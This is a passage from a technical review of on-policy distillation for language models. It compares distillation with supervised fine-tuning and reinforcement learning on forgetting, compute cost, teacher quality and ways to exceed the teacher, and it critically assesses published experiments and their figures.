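Piskorz and colleagues also tested advocates' claim that on-policy training preserves a model's earlier skills. They measured how each student's average score changed on seven benchmarks outside the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. At the low learning rate, the average changed by at most 1.3 points. At the high rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. With forward KL, the low rate prevented most of this loss without reducing accuracy on the trained tasks.

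They then trained on Countdown at six learning rates. The students forgot more at higher rates, and at the same rate, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. With Qwen at the high rate, forgetting generally increased as the source of the text shifted from teacher to student, the opposite of what we would expect if the advocates were right.

A related claim is that on-policy training changes fewer of a model's parameters. Piskorz and colleagues found that 85–90% of parameters moved by less than one millionth at the low learning rate, and 52–60% did at the high one. In every matched comparison, training on teacher-written text kept at least as many parameters below that threshold as on-policy training did.

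The claim about parameters comes partly from Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who compared published models before and after different kinds of training. Piskorz and colleagues looked up the learning rates used to train those models. The median was 0.000005 for SFT and 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning and preference training, so the methods that changed fewer parameters also had a median rate ten times lower. The published models differ in other ways too, but learning rate could explain much of the difference in how many parameters changed.

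### Longer answers

Errors have few chances to accumulate in answers of about 100 tokens, and teachers that are right on up to 99% of the problems are good models to imitate. The theory of Foster and colleagues and of Sriraman and colleagues suggests that teacher-written text should do well under these conditions. An experiment with longer answers is therefore a more demanding test.

Piskorz and colleagues compared training on student-written and teacher-written text in mathematics, using a teacher whose solutions averaged 622 tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct taught a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size for 1,000 steps on 20,000 problems, and both models wrote at the same temperature. The student began at 53.1% on the 500-problem MATH test and finished between 53.3% and 59.0% across the eight combinations of text source, divergence and learning rate. Reverse KL on the student's own text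 at the low learning rate did best. With divergence and learning rate held equal, student-written text also did better on average than teacher-written text.

Compounding errors would predict this result, but the evidence is weak. Each combination was run once, and its reported score is the highest test score among checkpoints saved every 100 steps. Taking the maximum inflates the score more for runs whose accuracy fluctuates more, and the highest and lowest reported scores were less than six points apart. Forgetting still depended mainly on the learning rate. Scores on other skills fell from about 41% to 34–36% at the high rate and hardly changed at the low one.

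No student in these experiments had more than 1.5 billion parameters or wrote more than about 2,000 tokens, and the limit on size may matter as much as the limit on length. Reasoning models write many times that many tokens, and Li and colleagues found on-policy distillation unstable at 10,000 tokens and beyond. Longer outputs could therefore make training on student-written text more necessary and good feedback on it harder to get.

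### What a filter on the teacher's text changes

In practice, developers who fine-tune on a teacher's solutions often discard the wrong ones first. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, point out that this kind of SFT differs from on-policy distillation in two things at once. One is whose text the teacher responds to. The other is which of the teacher's behaviour reaches the student, because the filter passes on only correct solutions while on-policy distillation passes on whatever the teacher would do next. (The loss differs as well, since SFT uses one token per position and their on-policy runs used reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.)

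They tested both methods on models that read images as well as text, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL teacher, a 2-billion-parameter student, and four random seeds throughout. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher finished 99% of its solutions. With 300 training questions, on-policy distillation scored 82.6% and filtered SFT 79.9%. With all 3,000, filtered SFT scored higher, at 84.0% to 82.5%.

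The on-policy lead at 300 questions came largely from training SFT for too long. Its 302 updates went through the same small set of solutions about 20 times. When Yang and colleagues cut SFT to 38 updates, it scored 81.6%, and the on-policy lead shrank from 2.7 points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. They chose 38 updates by looking at the test scores, which slightly favours SFT.

On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the teacher ran out of its 1,536-token limit on 22% of the problems, and the order reversed. The table gives results for 900 training problems:

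| Model | Finished its answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% | 57.0% |
| Student before training | 65% | 36.6% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 76% | 48.1% |
| SFT on finished solutions, right or wrong | 74% | 47.3% |
| SFT on all solutions | 69% | about 44.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40.2% |
| On-policy distillation after SFT on correct solutions | 62% | 42.2% |

On-policy distillation scored 7.9 points lower than filtered SFT, and 6.6 of those points came from problems that only one of the two students finished. Allowing 4,096 tokens at test time widened the gap, because the SFT student then finished most of its incomplete answers while the on-policy student finished few of its own.

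The filter accounts for a little under half of the 7.9 points, since SFT on all solutions lost 3.6 of them. The filter's effect came mostly from whether the solutions were finished, not whether they were correct. The other 4.2 points separate on-policy distillation from unfiltered SFT, which differ in both the source of the text and the loss. This comparison has another confound, because the unfiltered data included an added end token, which may have taught the student to stop.

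The last row of the table shows that on-policy training can also remove a skill. The SFT student ended 79% of its training outputs within the limit during the first five steps, but only 54% between steps 21 and 40. The teacher's predictions provided little signal to stop. In outputs that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability of ending the answer stayed below 0.1% at every position, compared with 98% at the point where finished outputs stopped. Switching to forward KL, which had helped Zhang and colleagues' students to end their answers, made no difference here. That makes sense if the teacher gives stopping a low probability, because forward KL only trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

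Yang and colleagues do not claim that the teacher caused the failure. The student and the teacher might both fail to finish the hardest problems, and no experiment used a teacher trained to finish from these prefixes. Still, when the teacher continued the on-policy student's outputs from the 256th token for up to 512 more tokens, it finished 16% of the outputs that had originally run to the limit and about 80% of the others.

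### Storing the student's text

A third option, between fresh student-written text and teacher-written text, is to use text that the student wrote earlier. In offline on-policy distillation, the student writes all the outputs once, before training begins, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses the outputs and scores. Strictly speaking, the outputs are off-policy after the first update, but the prefixes still come from a model close to the current student.

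*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh and stored text with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The stored version was the paper's own reproduction of Lightning-OPD, a method by Wu, Han and Cai (2026). Both versions started from the same SFT student and took the same number of steps. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics competitions and two editions of a programming benchmark.

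| Test | 1.7B student, fresh | 1.7B student, stored | 4B student, fresh | 4B student, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 19.8% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.5% | 24.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 14.9% | 15.8% | 39.9% | 40.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 13.3% | 10.1% | 39.3% | 40.4% |

Stored text did at least as well as fresh text in mathematics and somewhat worse on code for the smaller student. Training on stored text took about 11 GPU hours, compared with 46 for fresh text. With one seed, differences of a point or so mean little, but there is no sign that fresh text improved results enough to justify four times the computation.

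Two features of the set-up probably helped. Training lasted only about 150 steps, so the student had little time to drift away from its stored text. Lightning-OPD also requires that the teacher scoring the text be the one that wrote the student's SFT data, a condition *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also applies. The student's outputs then resemble the teacher's from the start, and the teacher is more likely to give useful feedback on them. Ai and colleagues compared fresh with stored student text but did not test continued training on teacher-written text, so their results don't show that the text had to come from the student.

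Reuse makes a teacher's mistakes more persistent because the student repeatedly receives the same bad feedback. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 55.0% with all stored outputs at full weight and 55.5% without those for problems the teacher had failed to solve. Keeping the outputs for those problems at a reduced weight gave 56.4%, so a teacher's failure on a problem is a reason to trust its feedback less, but not to discard it. Ai and colleagues then set a separate weight for each output. They first trained a copy of the student on the problems the teacher had solved, and gave more weight to outputs that this training had made more probable. That raised the average to 57.1% and roughly doubled the computing time.

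A developer can also refresh the text occasionally and make several updates on each batch. *REVO* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which reused text goes out of date. The stored next token may no longer be one the student would produce, which is easy to fix by sampling a new token from the current student at the same prefix. The prefix itself may also have become less typical of the student, and fixing that would mean regenerating the output.

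The exact correction for an outdated prefix is to weight it by its probability under the current student divided by its probability under the older one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If the current student is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and one such prefix would dominate the update. REVO instead uses the average ratio per token, here 1.01, with an upper limit. This keeps training stable but corrects very little of the mismatch. Even so, REVO with 50 rounds of text generation matched or beat ordinary on-policy distillation with 200 rounds for three student-teacher pairs. REVO also gives more weight to tokens from which the student can still learn, so this result doesn't show how much the outdated prefixes hurt performance.

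### Why GKD's students gained more

GKD's students did better on school maths when they trained on more student-written text, even under forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues, however, found that who writes the text hardly matters under forward KL. Both results can be right because the two experiments differed in how much students could still learn from the fixed text.

GKD's student was trained on the fixed solutions during SFT and then many more times during distillation. Piskorz and colleagues' students had not been through SFT on the tasks, and with 4,800 outputs per run, each prompt came up only once or twice on average, so the teacher-written text was new to them. The ChartQA results also suggest that repetition matters, since more than half of the on-policy lead at 300 questions disappeared when SFT repeated its data less often.

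Repetition explains less of GKD's gains in summarisation, but those students had also already undergone SFT on the same articles. The teachers also differed. GKD's maths teacher was weak and had not generated the fixed solutions, whereas Piskorz and colleagues' Llama teachers solved most of the problems and generated the text themselves.

The two studies also address different questions. Piskorz and colleagues compared ways to teach a new task to a general-purpose student, and for short answers, training on teacher-written text with forward KL worked as well as any other method they compared. Agarwal and colleagues measured what a second stage adds after SFT has gained what it can from the fixed text, which is closer to how developers now use on-policy distillation.

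## Can teacher feedback replace the reward?

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both train a student on its own text, so neither has an obvious advantage in repairing the mismatch between training and use. They differ in their training signal, since distillation uses a teacher's feedback and reinforcement learning uses a reward. Comparing two copies of the same student, trained identically except for this signal, indicates how useful the teacher's feedback is relative to the reward.

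### Qwen's comparison

Alibaba's researchers ran such a test for the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their largest models went through four stages of training after pre-training, two of them reinforcement learning. Six smaller models went through only two steps, SFT on the large models' answers and then on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. To test the second step, the researchers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first in two ways, using only maths and programming prompts.

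| Test | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
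| GPU hours for this step | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The researchers also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because pass@64 rose after distillation but not after reinforcement learning. This evidence is weak, because each AIME has 30 problems and pass@64 rose by one problem on each. The differences in average accuracy are more reliable, since they are based on 64 attempts at each AIME problem.

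The conditions favoured distillation. The student had already learned from the large models' answers, so it probably reasoned much like its teacher, a similarity Li and colleagues found to matter. The possible teachers were also well ahead of it, with final scores of 81.4% and 85.7% on AIME 2024. The 1,800 GPU hours almost certainly exclude the teachers' own training, since reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter student alone took ten times as many.

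### From 60% to 70%

In October 2025, Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of this comparison. Its researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers by QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four outputs each.

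The essay puts the saving in compute at 9 to 30 times, but the baseline is a run that nobody carried out. SFT results had been improving steadily with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the researchers extrapolated this trend to estimate that SFT would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The ratios differ in what they count:

| Saving | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9 times | the student's training under SFT, with the teacher's answers treated as free, against all the work of both models in distillation |
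| 18 times | the same comparison in GPU hours, since scoring finished text runs well in parallel |
| 30 times | as in the first row, plus the cost of generating the teacher's answers for SFT |

All three ratios leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including them lowers the ratio of 9 to about 3 and the ratio of 30 to about 4. The larger ratios apply to a developer who already has the fine-tuned checkpoint, and the smaller ones to a developer who starts from the base model. None of these ratios includes training the teacher.

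Thinking Machines did not run reinforcement learning in this experiment. Its table lists Qwen's result, rounded to 68%, with an estimate that Qwen's run used about as much compute as SFT on 2 million prompts. The essay therefore confirms that distillation can reach about 70% with little compute, but the claim that distillation beats reinforcement learning still depends on Qwen's one comparison.

### One score per output or one per token

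A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information per output, whatever its length, and reaches that maximum only if the student succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it gives an average of 0.08 bits. GRPO also needs the answers it compares to differ in score. With 16 answers and a 1% success rate, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the update. A teacher provides a number for every token, so a 5,000-token output gets 5,000 numbers even if its answer is wrong.

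To measure how much this denser feedback helps, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used the result as a teacher for the original Qwen3-8B-Base. The reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and distillation reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10. Distillation used an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute, a larger reduction than in steps, because it also worked with shorter outputs and smaller batches. The outputs could be shorter because a teacher can score an unfinished answer, whereas the reward requires a complete one.

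This experiment isolates the signal better than Qwen's does, because the teacher has no more parameters than the student and started from the same weights. It also shows a limit of the argument, because the teacher first needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Producing this one student therefore took more computation in total than reinforcement learning alone. According to the essay, reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and distillation copies the strategy once the search is over.

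The number of tokens also overstates how much the student learns. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked at the rewards that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student for each token. Just over half were below 0.0001 in absolute value, including 29% that were exactly zero. Where the student was nearly certain of the next token, the teacher usually was too.

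Even the tokens that carry a signal repeat much of it. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) had R1-Distill-1.5B write 64 answers to a single maths problem, then trained it on the opening of each, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. Lengthening the opening from 1,024 to 7,168 tokens added little accuracy, although the later tokens were useful on their own. When the researchers trained only on the fourth block of 1,024 tokens, the gap between the two models' log-probabilities shrank by 92% in that block and by 54% in the first block, which this run had not trained on. Feedback on one part of an answer evidently teaches much of what feedback on other parts would. An experiment with one problem and one pair of models can't establish where returns diminish, but in fuller training runs on maths, randomly limiting the length of the outputs cut the compute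 per update by more than half with no loss of accuracy.

Dense feedback explains why distillation is fast, but it doesn't fully explain Qwen's result, because the reinforcement learning run used ten times the GPU hours and still scored lower. Qwen's teachers could also solve problems that the student would seldom have solved by chance.

### How developers use it

By 2026, several developers had made on-policy distillation a late stage of training, mostly to combine skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each field, such as maths, programming or following instructions. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards designed for its field. A single student then learns from the experts by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Zhang notes that DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary because it considers one-token estimates, which take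 less compute, too noisy.

Xiaomi follows a similar plan for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), each teacher excels in its own field after training on field-specific rewards. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the student equalled or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. However, the method depended on the teachers' origin. In a test with a smaller student, training became unstable when a stronger outside model replaced a maths teacher from the student's own line.

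Z.ai trained GLM-5 in several rounds of reinforcement learning with different goals, and each round risked eroding what the model had learned before. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage that uses distillation to recover lost skills. The final checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers, on prompts from their own training sets. The student generates only one answer to each prompt, since the teacher's probabilities remove the need to compare a group of answers.

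Developers disagree on whether to keep a reward in the student's training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that learns from twelve specialists and is trained only to minimize its divergence from the relevant one. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5, the successor to Xiaomi's model, adds an outcome reward to the teacher's signal. Meta puts distillation before reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that a student that first learned from the larger Muse Spark consistently did better after reinforcement learning than one that went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

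### Does the teacher have to be right?

A reward depends on whether the answer is correct, but the teacher's feedback includes no such check. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that the teacher can solve the training problems. They paired each of two students with two teachers, one that had received additional reinforcement learning and one that was a larger model trained with the same recipe as the student. For each student, they selected 7,000 maths problems that both its teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed, based on one attempt per teacher at each problem. The table gives the change in the student's average accuracy on six competition tests.

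| Student and starting accuracy | Teacher | Additional reinforcement learning | Both teachers solved | Both teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5% | JustRL-1.5B | yes | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5% | R1-Distill-7B | no | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0% | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | yes | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0% | Qwen3-8B | no | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Scores depended heavily on the choice of teacher and only slightly on the choice of problems. The small lead for the failed problems may be due to chance, since each score averages only four attempts at fairly short tests.

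Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation succeeds whether or not the supervision is correct. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that it succeeds whether or not the teacher reaches the right answer on its own. One failed attempt doesn't mean that the teacher can't solve a problem, because a teacher that succeeds 30% of the time will fail a single attempt 70% of the time. More importantly, the student never sees the teacher's attempt. The teacher scores the student's steps, and it can recognise a bad step in a problem that it can't finish, as a maths tutor might. Its feedback on the student's text can therefore be right even when its own answer is wrong.

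Thinking Machines found other evidence that the individual problems matter little. Its researchers distilled on a single calculus problem about a limit, using 5,120 student outputs, and the student came close to its teacher's AIME score. The student can't have learned the answers to that many competition problems from one calculus problem, so it must have learned a general way of working from its teacher.

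Yang and colleagues propose that part of this is where the model keeps several options open. They measure this with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over several. In the runs that worked, the student's entropy came to rise and fall more like the teacher's over the course of an answer. In the runs that failed, the two patterns matched fairly well from the start and the match improved little. They then built artificial teachers that combined one teacher's ranking of candidate tokens with another's entropy pattern. A successful teacher's entropy pattern was enough by itself to improve the student. They could also use the measure to identify the better teacher in advance for both students, though two students are a small sample for a prediction rule.

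### Training with neither a teacher nor a reward

Ding and Zhang go further and doubt that the teacher's knowledge contributes much to the improvement. They first examined the final-answer tokens on 500 problems for which Qwen3-1.7B had written one right and one wrong solution. They call the feedback noisy if the teacher gives a right answer a negative reward or a wrong answer a positive one. Feedback was noisy for 31% of answers with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 51% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher gave negative rewards to 98% of the right answers and 97% of the wrong ones.

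Students trained only on the outputs with noisy answers did about as well as those trained only on the rest. This is weak evidence that students are insensitive to bad feedback in general, for two reasons. First, the final answer is a poor place to look for a teacher's mistakes. As in the arithmetic example, a competent teacher expects "21" after "7 × 3", and the useful feedback comes earlier. Second, selecting outputs by a few answer tokens leaves the feedback on all their other tokens in place.

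Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave a fixed reward of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities under the student. The student improved about as much on AIME 2024 as it did with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. With a fixed reward of +0.2 instead, the student collapsed within 40 steps. Penalizing a sampled token shifts probability to the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely, so the student learns to make fewer unlikely choices. Making the penalty stronger where the student's entropy was higher raised accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary distillation.

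Penalising unlikely tokens may have led the student back to long reasoning that Alibaba had already taught it by distillation from large models. Ding and Zhang used Qwen3-1.7B as the student, with its long reasoning mode switched off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives this model 13.4% on AIME 2024 in that mode and 48.3% with long reasoning on. The difference of 34.9 points is close to the 35.4 points that Ding and Zhang's final method gained over the untrained model. In the run with the fixed penalty, the answers also grew to about 12,000 tokens. Recovered reasoning wouldn't necessarily account for the gains that Ding and Zhang report in other model families.

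Their explanation also fits badly with Yang and colleagues' results. The average reward at any prefix is zero or negative for every teacher, so if penalties on unlikely tokens were all that mattered, Qwen3-8B should have helped Qwen3-1.7B about as much as Qwen3-4B-RL-Math did. It raised accuracy by about one point, compared with 13 for Qwen3-4B-RL-Math. Qwen3-8B may have penalised the wrong tokens, but that would mean it matters which tokens the teacher penalises. Ding and Zhang have found another way to improve a student, and it may overlap with what distillation does, but their result doesn't show that distillation works the same way.

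### A reward at second hand

The main objection to calling distillation a substitute for the reward is that developers may have already trained the teacher with rewards. If so, the teacher's probabilities reflect those rewards, and the student can benefit from them even if its own training uses none.

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues (not the group that studied entropy) gave this a mathematical basis by recovering the reward from a comparison of a fully trained teacher with the model it came from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea. It uses the shift that reinforcement learning produced between R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B as a training signal for Qwen3-1.7B, then does the same with the shift from a second pair of models. This method is designed to train the student on the effect of a reward that was used to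 train another model.

The same objection applies to Qwen's comparison. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems raised Qwen3-235B-A22B, a possible teacher, from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024. Before that training, it scored below the 74.4% that the 8-billion-parameter student reached through distillation. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher's link to rewards was even less direct. The researchers based their cost figures on Qwen3-32B but used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which scored slightly higher in that role and which Alibaba had distilled from models trained with rewards.

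The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the teacher's training and keep the student the same. In Li and colleagues' comparison, R1-Distill-7B became a much better teacher after reinforcement learning. Its size and origin had not changed, so most of the extra gain must come from the reward. Yang and colleagues' table shows the same pattern, in that teachers were useful if they had received additional reinforcement learning and nearly useless if they hadn't, although these teachers also differed in size.

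A teacher can be useful without having been trained with a reward. The T5 teachers in the GKD experiments and the teachers in MiniLLM were trained by SFT, and their students still improved. Those teachers were larger than their students and could pass on what their size had allowed them to learn from ordinary text. A teacher needs something that the student lacks, and training with a reward is one way to provide it, and the usual way in recent work on reasoning.

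Distillation can also save compute despite this objection, because one teacher can serve many students. Suppose that every model takes as long to train as Qwen's student, which is 17,920 GPU hours with reinforcement learning or 1,800 with distillation. Training one teacher with rewards and distilling it into one student then takes 19,720 hours, more than training the student with rewards directly. For six students, the number of small models in the Qwen3 family, one teacher and six distillations take 28,720 hours, compared with 107,520 for six separate reinforcement learning runs. A large teacher takes more compute than this example assumes, but developers often train one anyway to use as a model in its own right.

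A developer with no stronger model to learn from still has to train a teacher with rewards. DeepSeek and Xiaomi train specialist teachers this way, then use distillation instead of a further round of reinforcement learning across all fields at once.

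## What does a reward add that imitation cannot?

When a student matches its teacher exactly, both KL divergences are zero and so is every token's reward, $\log q - \log \pi$, so the student can learn nothing more from the teacher. If the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, the student also solves 60%. A reward for correct answers still distinguishes that 60% from the other 40%, so training can continue. Some students in the GKD and MiniLLM experiments scored higher than their teachers, but the distillation objectives were not designed to produce that.

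### Extrapolating past the teacher

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues raise this ceiling with their scaling factor $c$, which makes the ideal student proportional to $q^{c}\rho^{1-c}$, where $\rho$ is the reference model. Suppose that reinforcement learning turned $\rho$ into the teacher, using a reward $r$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from $\rho$. At the optimum of that training, $q \propto \rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, and therefore

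$$q^{c}\rho^{1-c} \;\propto\; \rho\, e^{c\,r/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of the same reinforcement learning with a smaller penalty weight, $\beta/c$. With $c = 1.25$, the student's target is the model that the teacher would have become under a 20% weaker penalty. Extrapolation surpasses the teacher by optimizing the teacher's own reward more strongly. If the teacher was not trained with a reward, extrapolating beyond it does not necessarily produce a better model.

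In the main test, the student was Qwen3-4B without its long reasoning mode. The two teachers were copies of the same model, one trained with GRPO on 57,000 maths problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. The table gives average accuracy on four maths competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
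| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Standard distillation ($c = 1$) | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Extrapolation ($c = 1.25$) | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Standard distillation trains the student to match the teacher, and it came within half a point of the teacher on both averages. Given differences of that size, the 2.0-point lead in maths is more convincing than the 0.9-point lead in programming. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher only to 46.9%, so the student's lead is larger than the teacher's gain from that extra training. At $c = 1.5$, training could become unstable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratios are large only because of bias. Its answers also grew longer as $c$ rose.

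The teacher's performance limits a student only if the student can get near it. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7% on maths. The student reached 42.6% with standard distillation and 45.3% with extrapolation. Both scores are far below the teacher's, so the limit was probably the student's capacity or the length of training.

Imitating a weaker teacher lowers a student's performance, but a reward derived from how reinforcement learning changed that teacher can still improve the student. R1-Distill-7B fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 when it imitated JustRL-1.5B, which scores 51.3%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* instead uses only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model, and penalises the student for moving away from its own starting point. This method raised R1-Distill-7B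 from 56.7% to 63.1%. With the same small model, it also raised Qwen3-4B, in its stronger reasoning mode, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

### Advice the student can use

Extrapolation relies on the teacher's preferences at every token. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) use final rewards to decide which of those preferences the student should follow. They define a token's advantage as the student's success rate after that token minus the student's average success rate from the prefix before it. Suppose the teacher prefers a method that works for it 90% of the time. If the student would succeed 20% of the time after the method's first token and 30% on average from the prefix, the token's advantage is −0.1, but ordinary distillation still trains the student towards it.

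Their method multiplies the forward KL push towards each teacher token by its advantage. Measuring every advantage directly would require many new continuations, so they estimate the whole objective from ordinary student rollouts. Let $\tilde R$ be a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Training then maximises

$$\frac{\tilde R}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_a q(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{q(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)},$$

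where all probabilities depend on the prefix and $\pi$ is the student that wrote the text. After a success, the update favours the tokens that the student wrote, most strongly where the teacher also liked them, over the teacher's alternatives. After a failure, it does the reverse. Sabbaghi and colleagues cap $w_t$ at 4 so that rare tokens don't dominate.

This removes the ceiling, because if student and teacher are identical, every $w_t$ is 1 and the second term starts with no gradient, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that a small enough ideal step with their method never lowers the student's expected reward, whereas a step towards a better teacher can. Distillation with a separate reward term, which GKD allows, can still lower it too. The proof assumes that the student's probabilities can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a network with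 shared parameters.

In maths, Qwen3-4B-Instruct taught Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Held-out problems | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 14.7% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| SFT | 68.0% | 23.3% | 53.5% | 12.6% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 22.3% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| GRPO plus distillation | 72.8% | 25.0% | 55.8% | 12.1% |
| Distillation, forward KL | 73.2% | 32.1% | 61.8% | 16.0% |
| Advantage-weighted distillation | 78.4% | 35.0% | 65.1% | 15.8% |

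The last two rows differ in their sampling settings as well as in the advantage. In the new method, students sampled at temperature 0.8 from the full vocabulary, while in ordinary distillation they sampled at 1.1 with unlikely tokens excluded. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary distillation because they reproduced that method's best results, but some of the new method's lead could still come from the sampling.

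The method also worked without a stronger model, when the student acted as its own teacher with a worked solution in its prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 52.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.7% for ordinary self-distillation and 30.6% for GRPO. But on 50 biology questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 36% to 32%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44%.

A separate test shows why the teacher's feedback might need filtering. Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced one token in each of 512 student answers with the teacher's top choice, then had the student complete the answer from there. Where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer right in 9.6% of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they report no control in which the student completes the answer again from its own token. Still, the near-even split is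 consistent with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that teacher feedback on single tokens is barely better than neutral on average.

### The gap between writing and judging

In these experiments, the reward came from a check with access to the right answer or test cases. It is harder to see what a reward can add when developers learn it from the same data they could have trained the model on directly. This is usually the case with human preferences, where people pick the better of two outputs. An offline method trains the model on those choices. An online method first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to score new outputs from the model being trained.

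Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that the detour should gain nothing. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the original choices, and sampling more text doesn't create any. They make this exact for the standard model of preferences, in which

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in reward into a probability. The offline route puts $\log\pi(y)$ in place of $r(y)$ and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that best fits the choices. The online route fits $r$ first, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, which is proportional to $e^{r}$. If reward models and policies can represent the same functions, the best-fitting reward is $\log\hat\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, reinforcement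 learning leads back to the policy that the offline route had already found.

They also doubt the argument from imitation learning that a learner needs to see its own mistakes to recover from them, because a language model can't take back a token. This objection seems too strong for reasoning models, which can write a correction, but it is fair for short summaries, the task they studied.

In practice, online training worked better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text. Both methods used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the new pair. Both methods used the same starting model, human data and number of updates. Across different amounts of preference data, the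 win rate judged by GPT-4o was a roughly constant 10 to 12 points higher for the online summaries than for the offline ones.

Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so more training text doesn't seem to explain this. The paper's preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging whether a summary is good is simpler than writing a good one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model can learn it from data that would not be enough to learn the full policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward. This fits the finding that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose the best of several about as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model.

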